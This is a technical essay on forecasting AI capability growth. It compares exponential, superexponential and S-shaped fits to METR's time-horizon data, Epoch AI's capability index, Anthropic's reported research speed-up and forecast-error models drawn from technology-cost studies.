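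METR's suite combines very short tasks, which take people a few seconds, with the longer HCAST tasks. Because errors add up over many steps, a small gain in reliability matters much more on long tasks. If a task has 50 steps and allows no mistakes, a system that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete it 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete it 61% of the time. But METR's curve has only one slope for both kinds of task. Lewis finds that the trend in METR's scores steepens at about the point where systems have mastered the very short tasks and begin to improve on the longer ones.

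The benchmarks in the index released since 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as steep as the earlier ones. If ability rises by one unit a year, the log-odds of the score rise by 1 a year on a benchmark with a steepness of 1, and by 1.5 a year on one with a steepness of 1.5. The program still finds a gain of one unit a year if it estimates both steepnesses correctly, but if it wrongly gives both a steepness of 1, progress appears to speed up by half.

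The index estimates the steepness of each benchmark, so it should correct for most of this. But the penalty in the version that Lewis examined pulled those estimates closer together. The newer benchmarks were 1.5 times as steep as the older ones with the penalty, and about twice as steep without it. If two is the right ratio, the usual fit, which includes the penalty, could overstate progress on the newer benchmarks by as much as a third.

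Both the combined index and METR's measure may also have shifted towards what the newest systems do best, which would be a problem even if the steepness were estimated correctly. Many of the newer benchmarks test maths, programming and multi-step reasoning, as do METR's longer tasks. AI companies have concentrated on these skills since they began releasing reasoning systems, which work through a problem at length before answering.

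The strong correlation between the index and log horizons can't rule this out. If both trends bend upwards together, plotting one against the other still gives a straight line, whether the cause is faster progress or a shared distortion. Lewis says his evidence is far from conclusive. An index that Epoch AI built from WeirdML alone showed no speed-up, which fits his account because WeirdML isn't steep. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning systems arrived. It also suggests that companies haven't trained for WeirdML's unusual format, which allows five attempts and no outside tools.

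### Human time and successful prediction

The best reply to Lewis's point about units is that METR measures ability in human time, which Nguyen and Fithian call the key idea behind METR's chart. A doubled horizon therefore has a meaning that a doubled index score lacks. Nguyen and Fithian think the index makes the opposite compromise, since it can combine many benchmarks only because it doesn't need human times for them.

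Lewis objects that a task has no fixed length, because a more able person would finish it sooner. But he suggests that less able people take longer by a roughly constant factor. If so, timing different people would raise or lower the horizons without changing the doubling time.

Measuring tasks in human time doesn't remove a shared distortion. Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curve doesn't test for one either, because their statistical models assume that a gain in ability raises the log-odds of success equally on short and long tasks. Allowing the gain to differ between short and long tasks would test Lewis's explanation more directly.

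A measure can also be trusted more if it predicts results that nobody used to build it. Epoch AI tested eight candidate curves on the index and on the logarithm of METR's horizons. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured how well the curve predicted results for systems released over the following six months, then added the next system and repeated the process. This tests a trend but not whether every index point stands for the same amount of capability, which a forecaster may not need to know.

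The conversion to hours has also been reasonably accurate so far. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an ability of 2.65. Adding 0.55 units a year brings the best systems to about 3.34 by November 2026, which the formula converts to 38 hours. The interval for the yearly gain gives a range of 24 to 66 hours. By that month, according to Faisal's report, the best systems were completing tasks about a working week long, about four doublings beyond GPT-5's horizon. But METR's own trend was just as accurate. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes on TH1.1, a doubling time of 131 days gives about 40 hours for the same month.

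## Is the growth exponential, faster than exponential or S-shaped?

A single doubling time describes a trend only if growth is exponential. If the doubling time keeps getting shorter, growth is superexponential, and the line on a logarithmic chart bends upwards. If growth looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling, it is S-shaped. Researchers have fitted all three shapes to METR's time horizons, and the differences between them are small over a few years of data.

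### Three curves through the same two years

The usual formula for an S-curve is

H(t) = K / (1 + 2^(−(t − m)/T)),

where K is the ceiling and m is the midpoint, the date at which the curve reaches half its ceiling. Long before the midpoint, the power of 2 is much larger than 1, so the 1 hardly matters and

H(t) ≈ K × 2^((t − m)/T).

A logistic S-curve starts out growing almost exponentially, with a nearly constant doubling time. It is 11% below that early exponential three doubling times before its midpoint, 33% below one doubling time before, and 50% below at the midpoint. The estimate of a single model's time horizon is usually uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction, so an S-curve can reach its midpoint before the shortfall can be distinguished from measurement error.

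A simple superexponential curve adds a squared term to the logarithm:

log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + a × t + c × t².

The number of doublings per month is now a + 2ct, which rises steadily if c is positive.

The table compares three invented curves. The exponential doubles every 4 months. The superexponential has a = 0.2 and c = 0.00208, so its doubling time falls from 5 to 3.3 months over the first two years. The S-curve has T = 3.4 months and reaches its midpoint at month 24.

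| Month | S-curve | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 6 | 33 minutes | 28 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 12 | 1 hour 44 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes | 1 hour 5 minutes |
| 18 | 4 hours 54 minutes | 3 hours 46 minutes | 3 hours 14 minutes |
| 24 | 10 hours 40 minutes | 10 hours 40 minutes | 10 hours 40 minutes |
| 36 | 20 hours | 85 hours | 159 hours |
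| 48 | 21 hours | 683 hours | 3,600 hours |

During the first two years, the highest and lowest curves never differ by more than a factor of about 1.6. By month 36 they differ by a factor of 8, and by month 48 by a factor of 170.

One could look for the bend by estimating c and its standard error. With five AI systems released six months apart and a typical scatter of 0.27 doublings around the curve, the standard error is 0.0020, almost as large as c. Two more years of releases at the same pace would cut it to about a fifth of that, but by then the curves would be far enough apart to distinguish without estimating c.

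### Epoch AI's test on later data

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so a good fit is weak evidence that the curve is right. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI therefore tested each curve on AI systems released after the ones used to fit it. The study covered four measures: Epoch AI's capability index, the logarithm of METR's TH1.1 horizons, an index of maths benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML.

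| Candidate curve | How the measure grows |
|---|---|
| Straight line | By the same amount every year |
| Reasoning split | Along one line for reasoning systems and another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | Along a line that may change slope once |
| Log-augmented line | Slightly faster over time |
| Quadratic | With a slope that rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | As a power of time greater than 1 |
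| Exponential | With a slope that rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | Towards infinity at a finite date |

The study uses the logarithms of METR's horizons, so a straight line means a constant doubling time and a steepening curve means growth that is faster than exponential. None of the eight curves levels off at a ceiling, so the study compares steady growth with faster growth and doesn't directly test for an S-curve, although the piecewise line could have bent downwards if growth had slowed.

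The first round of fitting used data up to January 2024 for METR's horizons and up to June 2024 for the capability index. Epoch AI chose the six-month error as its main score before seeing the results, and it also calculated errors for the next release and for 3, 9 and 12 months.

It repeated the test on four versions of the data. One contained only record-setting systems, and another contained the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used daily values, and one of these interpolated between records so that a burst of releases wouldn't look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

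Three of the measures had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning systems and other systems predicted best. Reasoning systems started with a one-off jump, and their line was then roughly two to three times as steep as that of other systems. On METR's horizons, a slope that much steeper would shorten a doubling time of 8 months to between 2.7 and 4 months. For the WeirdML index, which hadn't sped up, a single straight line predicted best.

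Epoch AI couldn't settle on one curve because the ranking depended on a few data points. It checked this by rescoring the curves after dropping one system at a time, or a tenth of the days in the daily versions. It kept as a candidate any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials, and for each measure the candidates included several of the steepening curves.

A six-month forecast is also a weak test of whether growth is bending slightly away from an exponential. In the invented example, six months after the two-year record ends, the exponential reaches 30 hours and the superexponential 39, a gap that ordinary noise could hide. There is also little data for testing whether reasoning systems follow a separate trend. OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, in September 2024, so by April 2026 a separate line for such systems had at most 19 months of data.

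The curves still in contention have different implications for the doubling time. Under the reasoning split, growth in AI capability sped up once and has been exponential since, with a shorter doubling time. Under a quadratic, the doubling time is still falling.

Epoch AI also warns that "reasoning" covers several changes made within a few months of one another. Companies let systems use more computing power per answer, trained them more heavily by reinforcement learning (trial and error with automatic rewards), and had them write out their reasoning. The date of the speed-up is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the capability index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview was released, and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons to October 2024. Lewis's concern about shared distortions applies here too, since all three measures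 that sped up rely heavily on maths and programming.

### An S-curve that had already turned

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting AI systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025. The curve's midpoint is 6 June 2025, so on that fit growth had begun to slow before the paper came out in February 2026. Kwa and colleagues had also tried an S-curve, but its midpoint was far in the future.

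Much of the apparent advantage of the S-curve comes from how Ge and colleagues measured errors. Their curve minimises the squared error in minutes, while METR's line minimises the squared error in the logarithm of the horizon. The S-curve is typically off by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18. But a curve could put GPT-2's two-second horizon a hundred times too high and be off by only 3 minutes, while a 15% error on GPT-5's 138-minute horizon is 21 minutes. Measuring errors in minutes therefore gives almost no weight to the early years of the trend, when horizons rose from seconds to minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

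Their second statistical model separates two sources of progress:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

The base part is an S-curve in release date that represents gains from more data, larger systems and ordinary training. The reasoning part is another S-curve, set to zero for systems without reasoning. The two parts are multiplied because reasoning is of little use without a capable base. In the fit to METR's results, the base part reached its midpoint on 21 November 2024, and the reasoning part was projected to reach its midpoint on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

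Ge and colleagues argue that the exponential trend comes from a series of separate technologies, each taking over as the last one slows. In their view, growth would end without another breakthrough as large as reasoning. They support this with a theorem that the product of several evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing until the last curve's midpoint and then flattens.

The theorem can't explain why METR's horizons have grown faster since 2024. The percentage growth rate of an S-curve only falls, and the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, so the growth rate of the theorem's product can only fall too. The fitted version can speed up because its reasoning part switches on partway through.

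Results from later AI systems are strong evidence against the simple S-curve. The curve's midpoint was in June 2025, when the best horizons were between 94 minutes (o3) and 138 minutes (GPT-5). An S-curve's ceiling is twice its value at the midpoint, so this one's ceiling would be roughly 3 to 4.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the last system in the data, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the same tasks, though its interval went down to 1.8 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling. By November 2026 the best systems were completing tasks about a working week long.

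The two-part version has done little better. After June 2026, each of its parts could at most double, so the horizon could at most quadruple. Extending METR's TH1 trend from GPT-5 gives a horizon of about 7 hours around that time, which would limit later horizons to less than 28 hours. A 40-hour horizon exceeds that limit, although METR's move to new tasks could explain part of the difference. Opus 4.6 had also passed 7 hours several months earlier than the trend predicted.

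Ge and colleagues wanted to show that a plateau was plausible and that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile. They didn't present either curve as a firm forecast. One could rescue their account by adding a third S-curve, perhaps for AI's help with AI research, and nothing in the data rules that out. But if one could add another curve after each surprise, the account would fit any record and couldn't be used to predict when growth will next slow.

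### Four trajectories in METR's data

Moss's reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four possible trajectories of ability directly to the pass-or-fail results on TH1.1: a straight line (exponential growth in horizons), a quadratic, a power law and a curve with a ceiling. Moss compared them with a score that estimates how well each predicts results left out of the fit. The four scores were within about six points of one another, and the four curves' predicted probabilities matched actual success rates almost equally well.

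The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches each of two 50% horizons, with 95% ranges. Some forecasters have linked the 125-year horizon to the full automation of coding.

| Shape of ability over time | One working month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
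| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Curve with a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

The choice of shape moves the one-month date by up to ten months and the 125-year date by more than two and a half years. The curve with a ceiling makes an even larger difference because it usually flattens before reaching one month. Moss concluded that the choice between the shapes depends on the forecaster's prior beliefs.

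The power law could have bent either way, and the fitted curve bent upward, so Moss found no support for growth slower than exponential in that family of curves. This finding is limited, because a curve with a ceiling fitted the data about as well and implies that growth will soon stop.

A METR researcher replied that results going back to 2019 should narrow the choice of curve, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly steepening power law would fit best over the whole period. Moss then added the older systems, and the scores moved even closer together, to within about three points. The longer record has a visible kink just before Claude 3.5 Sonnet that no single smooth curve follows well. Two straight lines, as in Epoch AI's reasoning split, would fit it better, but Moss hadn't tried a line with a break in it.

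### Does the curve have to steepen?

One argument for superexponential growth doesn't rely on trend data. If someone eventually builds an AI system that can do tasks of any length, its time horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve is finite at every date, so horizons would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point to reach infinity.

Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a system which has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to use the same skills over several months. If so, each doubling of task length requires less new ability than the last.

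The formula for the time horizon shows how this could happen. A system's 50% horizon in minutes is 2^(α/β), where α is its log-odds of success on a one-minute task and β is the difficulty slope. With α fixed at 6, the horizon is 17 hours when β is 0.6, 68 hours when β is 0.5 and 546 hours when β is 0.4. As β approaches zero, the horizon goes to infinity even if the system gets no better at one-minute tasks.

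METR's results so far don't show β heading towards zero. Barry found that giving all AI systems the same difficulty slope predicted their results best, which would be surprising if the newest systems had a much flatter one. Todd notes that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% success but about on it at 80%. That pattern could come from a flattening curve or from noise.

The premise is also open to doubt. METR measures how often a system succeeds, not whether it does better than people, and people's success rates fall on long tasks too. A system's horizon stays finite as long as longer tasks give it more chances to fail, even if it outperforms every human at every task length. Reaching a very large horizon would still require fast growth at some stage, but horizons could double at a constant rate until they reach a year and start doubling faster only after that.

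*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, used one particular superexponential curve in its forecast. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 4.5 months. The time needed for n doublings is then

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

The first ten doublings take 29 months. All later doublings combined take less than 16 months, because the total cannot exceed 45 months, when the horizon becomes infinite.

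A forecast can use such a curve for a limited period and abandon it before it reaches infinity, as *AI 2027* did. But the curve's approach to infinity also affects the dates it gives before then. *AI 2027* started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and one of its thresholds for superhuman coding was a horizon of 10 years, or about 20,000 working hours. The curve reaches that threshold in 37 months from 15 minutes, and in 41 months from 15 seconds, a starting horizon 60 times shorter. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the shorter starting horizon would add 27 months instead of 4. The forecast therefore depends mainly on the assumed 10% reduction in each successive doubling time, and barely on what AI can do today.

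The 10% figure had little evidence behind it. It implies that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes 37% less time than going from one-day to two-day tasks. This may be true of people, who need few new skills to extend a project they already know how to run. But AI systems learn from examples, and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of afternoon-long ones. The original forecast held the figure fixed at 10%, but at 5% the infinite horizon would come after 90 months instead of 45.

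Past horizons aren't enough to estimate the missing number. The superexponential curve in the invented example never reaches infinity, but a curve in which each doubling takes 6.5% less time than the last would match it almost exactly for the first two years and then reach infinity at month 72. Moss tried a similar curve, which reaches an infinite horizon at an unknown date, but the estimate of that date hardly moved from the initial guess.

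The *AI 2027* forecast also added a separate speed-up to all its curves to account for AI's growing help with AI research, so even the curve it called exponential grew faster than exponentially. The evidence for this second mechanism is stronger, and most of it appeared in November 2026.

### Anthropic's index since October 2025

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its AI systems about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its AI systems.

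The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's index, AECI. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform* that a series of straight lines on such an index, each steeper than the last, amounts to faster-than-exponential growth in horizons. A 1.9-fold speedup would cut a doubling time of 4.3 months to 2.3 months.

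Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' systems lowered the ratio to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its systems may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it wouldn't necessarily settle the question.

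A single jump could account for part of the faster growth. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new class of systems above its Opus line. By Anthropic's calculation, it scored 5.8 points above the previous trend of 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1.0 points above that trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* found a similar jump in cybersecurity, where Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead.

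A straight line drawn through a jump overstates the underlying pace. Suppose an index that had been rising by 14 points a year speeds up to 21, or 1.5 times the old rate, and also makes a single jump of 5 points. It gains 26 points that year, which looks like 1.9 times the old rate. The next year, without another jump, it gains 21. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also reports that the speed-up around Mythos Preview ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 times, depending on where one places the break in the trend.

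dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found that the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. The ratio was 1.69 if the new line started ten weeks later, to give researchers time to use the new system. On this reading, progress has still sped up, but by less than METR's headline figure. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old pace.

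Results from unreleased systems are evidence against a jump with no change in the growth rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the results from public systems could be read as only a jump, but says the additional points from Anthropic's internal systems don't fit that account. Adding those points raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train systems, doesn't explain the acceleration. dprkay points out that even if it doesn't explain the steeper slope, a larger training run could still have caused the jump.

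nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of LessWrong posts, proposed a different explanation in November 2026. OpenAI's progress on the public capability index roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning systems, while Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company has thus had one speed-up, and the best systems overall haven't become four times as fast to improve. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year later. This would help explain why the ratio falls to 1.4 when other companies are included. It would also mean that growth is exponential again at a higher rate, with no reason to expect another doubling of the pace.

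METR's time horizons don't clearly show that the pace has recently doubled either. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours in November 2025. A year later the best systems were at about 40 hours, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If the doubling time had fallen from 4.3 months to 2.3 when Opus 4.5 came out, horizons would have reached about five working weeks by then, rather than one. The comparison is rough, because METR changed its tasks during the year and 40 hours is a round figure. Public horizons also lag behind those of Anthropic's internal models.

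Whether growth keeps getting faster depends largely on what is causing the speed-up. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes roughly 80% of the present speed-up to AI's help, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from the group behind *AI 2027*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their statistical model had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November 2026 below 4%. If METR's estimate is right, this is evidence that the feedback from AI to its own development is stronger than they had assumed.

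Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why AI's help would have to keep growing just to maintain a faster pace of progress. Progress depends on both training compute and better methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the work done, so researchers must do four to nine times as much. Each discovery is also harder to make than the last. Cotra thinks that after several months at the faster pace, researchers may need to do about ten times as much work, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally.

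If AI's help with research grows faster than discoveries get harder, the doubling time will keep shrinking. If the two balance, growth will be exponential at the new rate. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the speed-up so far rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold research back. A shortage could still do so later, as AI does more of the research and experiments become the slowest step.

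## How far ahead a fitted rate can be trusted

Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. By December 2027, 22 months later, that would become about 830 hours (five working months) if horizons double every 3.6 months, or about 106 hours (less than three working weeks) if they double every 7 months.

The gap between the two forecasts grows with time. Doubling times of 3.6 and 7 months correspond to 0.278 and 0.143 doublings per month, a difference of 0.135. After 6 months the forecasts are 0.8 doublings apart, a factor of 1.8. After 22 months they are 3 doublings apart, a factor of almost 8. An error in the starting horizon changes the forecast by the same factor at every date, but that factor can be large. The interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, turns the 830-hour forecast into a range from 370 to 4,600 hours. The choice of rate matters more than the width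 of that interval only for forecasts more than 27 months ahead.

### A random walk with drift

Both forecasts assume that the rate stays the same from now on. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied how far wrong that assumption usually goes. They treated the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost changes by an average amount at each step, plus a random shock. For time horizons, the same idea is

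log₂ H(t) = log₂ H(t − 1) + μ + n(t),

where μ is the drift, in doublings per step, and n(t) is a shock with standard deviation K. A shock is permanent, because the next step starts from wherever the last one ended. In an ordinary regression, by contrast, a system that lands above the line has no effect on where later systems will land.

Suppose a forecaster estimates μ as the average change over the last m steps and projects it τ steps ahead. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. Future shocks add up, and the sum of τ independent shocks has a variance of K²τ. The estimate of μ is also uncertain, with a variance of K²/m, and projecting it τ steps multiplies the error by τ, which gives K²τ²/m. The total variance of the forecast error is therefore

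K²(τ + τ²/m).

With quarterly steps, three years of past data (m = 12), a typical shock of K = 0.5 doublings and a forecast two years ahead (τ = 8), the variance of the forecast error is 0.25 × (8 + 64/12), or 3.33. The typical error would be the square root of that, 1.8 doublings, which makes the forecast too high or too low by a factor of 3.5. If the quarterly changes varied by the same amount, but only because of independent errors around a fixed line, the typical error would be about 0.5 doublings, a factor of 1.4. Intervals on a fitted slope are usually closer to the second result, so they can make a forecast look much more accurate than it is.

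Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data available then. They began with 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and polystyrene, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only the previous five yearly changes.

The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This appears to be because shocks persist, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Adding one number for this persistence, the same for every technology, made the predicted errors agree with the actual ones. The table applies both versions of the formula to the invented example.

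| Forecast made | Typical error, independent shocks | Typical error, persistent shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months ahead | factor of 1.4 | factor of 1.4 |
| 1 year ahead | factor of 2.2 | factor of 2.8 |
| 2 years ahead | factor of 3.5 | factor of 5.4 |
| 3 years ahead | factor of 5.5 | factor of 9.7 |
| 5 years ahead | factor of 13 | factor of 30 |

Farmer and Lafond also found that trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting pointless. Their forecasts improved when they used up to 16 past changes instead of 5, as they should if the underlying rates are fairly stable. More than 11 years ahead, there was some sign that progress was slower than forecast.

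K matters a great deal, and nobody has a good estimate of it for AI. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks. For time horizons that double every 7 months, their fitted relation would give a K of about 0.7 doublings a quarter, somewhat above the 0.5 in the example. But this extrapolates beyond DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in their data, and applies a relation fitted to costs to a quite different kind of measure.

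### Moore's law, Wright's law and what AI data lack

Forecasters call a constant percentage improvement per year Moore's law, even when the technology has nothing to do with transistors. Wright's law ties progress to experience instead. Each doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, cuts the unit cost by the same percentage:

cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w).

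If cumulative production grows exponentially, the cost falls exponentially too, and the two laws give the same forecast. Their forecasts differ only when the growth rate of production changes.

Nagy and colleagues compared Wright's law and Moore's law in 2013 on a set of technologies very similar to Farmer and Lafond's. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their finding that Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law not far behind, while Farmer and Lafond describe the result as roughly a tie. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the two laws nearly always erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. The historical record is therefore little help in choosing between them when they disagree. That case matters for AI because spending on computing power may not keep growing at its present pace.

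AI forecasters also have much less data. Farmer and Lafond could pool dozens of technologies, some with decades of yearly prices. METR's chart is a single series covering about seven years, with irregular release dates. Its unit is less stable than a dollar per watt, because METR has changed its tasks twice. Farmer and Lafond had a milder version of this problem with television sets, which got better as well as cheaper. Much of the change between records is also measurement error, which doesn't accumulate as real shocks do. Estimating K from the raw changes would conflate measurement error with real shocks.

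Forecasters also lack a long record of past AI forecasts to learn from. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, list the shortage of forecasts whose outcomes are known among the field's main weaknesses. They add that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A benchmark forecast that looks further ahead than that will often extend past the point where the benchmark can still measure progress.

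### If training compute grows more slowly

The nearest thing to Wright's law for time horizons uses computing power in place of cumulative production. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the fact that horizons and the compute used for AI research and training both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. Their theory rests on two assumptions:

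1. A system's horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, so a better algorithm works like extra compute.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also use compute. Ideas may get harder to find, so steady improvement requires a growing supply of it.

In the long run, the percentage growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is then proportional to that of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of total compute:

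future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth).

Halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of horizons, which means doubling the doubling time.

Whitfill and colleagues checked one step of this on two families of AI systems, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Systems in the same family were trained in nearly the same way and differ mainly in compute. The logarithm of the horizon should then rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. It roughly did (R² = 0.91), though the line flattened a little for the largest systems. They estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks and don't consider the test decisive.

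The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute keeps growing at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. The slowdown delays a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success the delay is seven years, because the 80% horizon starts out shorter and more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown.

By late 2026, the timeline in that forecast already looked out of date. Horizons were about 40 hours in November, two doublings short of a working month. They would reach a month in early 2028 at 7 months per doubling, or in mid-2027 at 3.6 months. Each doubling would have to take about three years to delay that until 2033. A slowdown would still matter for longer tasks. If the doubling time were 3.6 months until the start of 2028 and 7.2 months afterwards, a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) would arrive in early 2029 instead of mid-2028.

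The rule of proportion also fits the recent past badly. Horizons have doubled almost twice as fast since 2024 as before, so by that rule compute should have been doubling almost twice as fast too. But METR's study of Anthropic found that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the latest speed-up, so something other than compute must be able to change the rate.

Growth in research labour could partly offset slower growth in compute. Whitfill and colleagues left labour out of their main calculation because they assumed that compute, not researchers' time, limits progress. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out a runaway process in which AI systems improve AI software without more compute. They add labour back in an appendix. If labour and experimental compute count equally for algorithms, and algorithms contribute as much growth as training compute, then halving compute growth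 while doubling labour growth lowers horizon growth by only an eighth. The numbers are invented, but AI systems that do research would increase labour in this way. The compute forecast is best read as applying only if AI's help with research stays small, which was no longer a safe assumption by November 2026.

### If reinforcement learning was a one-off catch-up

A different argument for slower growth appeared in January 2026, soon after TH1.1 showed how fast horizons had been doubling. When companies began using reinforcement learning heavily to train reasoning systems in 2024, it took up a small share of their training compute, so they could increase it tenfold without spending much more overall. The argument is that this can't continue for long. If reinforcement learning begins at 3% of training compute and grows tenfold a year while the total triples, its share reaches 10% after one year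 and 33% after two. A third year at that pace would take it past 100%. Once it reaches that limit, it can grow only as fast as the total.

On this account, the fast growth was a catch-up that lengthened horizons without permanently raising their growth rate. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every 7 leaves horizons about 11 times longer than they would have been, which is two extra years of progress at the old rate. That gain remains, but the doubling time returns to 7 months in 2026 or 2027.

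AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* also considers the possibility that training AI systems to act over many steps produced a one-time gain from easy improvements. The group thought it more likely that such training would keep horizons growing faster than they did from 2019 to 2024, because it may lengthen them more per unit of compute than the earlier kind of training did.

Results from 2026 don't show clearly how far ahead a fitted rate can be trusted. The table shows two systems' horizons projected forward to November 2026, when the best systems had horizons of about 40 hours.

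| Doubling time | From Opus 4.5 (5 hours 20 minutes, November 2025) | From Opus 4.6 (12 hours, February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 54 hours | 75 hours |
| 4 months | 43 hours | 62 hours |
| 4.5 months | 34 hours | 52 hours |
| 5.5 months | 24 hours | 40 hours |
| 7 months | 17 hours | 31 hours |

Horizons doubled about every 4 months when measured from Opus 4.5, which shows no slowdown, but about every 5.5 months when measured from Opus 4.6, which looks like the start of a return to the old rate. The difference comes from a single estimate, the horizon of Opus 4.6, whose interval spans a factor of 12. If that model's true horizon was 8 hours, measuring from it also gives a doubling time of about 4 months.

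Other evidence suggests no slowdown through at least the middle of the year. In June, before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and judged the results consistent with roughly on-trend progress. In cybersecurity, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a doubling time of 4.7 months as of February 2026, down from an estimate of 8 months three months earlier. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

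Under the catch-up argument, the slowdown could come as late as 2027, so the argument hasn't failed yet. But it has become harder to test, because if AI systems are now speeding up research, they could keep the doubling time near 4 months even after the gains from reinforcement learning end.

### Dated forecasts and their results

Even a short record of dated forecasts is useful, because each forecast can be checked against results that weren't known when it was made. A curve's fit to past data doesn't provide that test.

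In their March 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues made a simple extrapolation from o1's horizon of 39 minutes. With a doubling time of 218 days, the horizon would reach one month about 4.8 years after o1's release, in the second half of 2029. The same extrapolation gives 6 hours for November 2026, when the best systems had horizons of about 40 hours, 2.7 doublings higher. Even a doubling time of 166 days, the fast end of the revised paper's interval, would have given only 13 hours.

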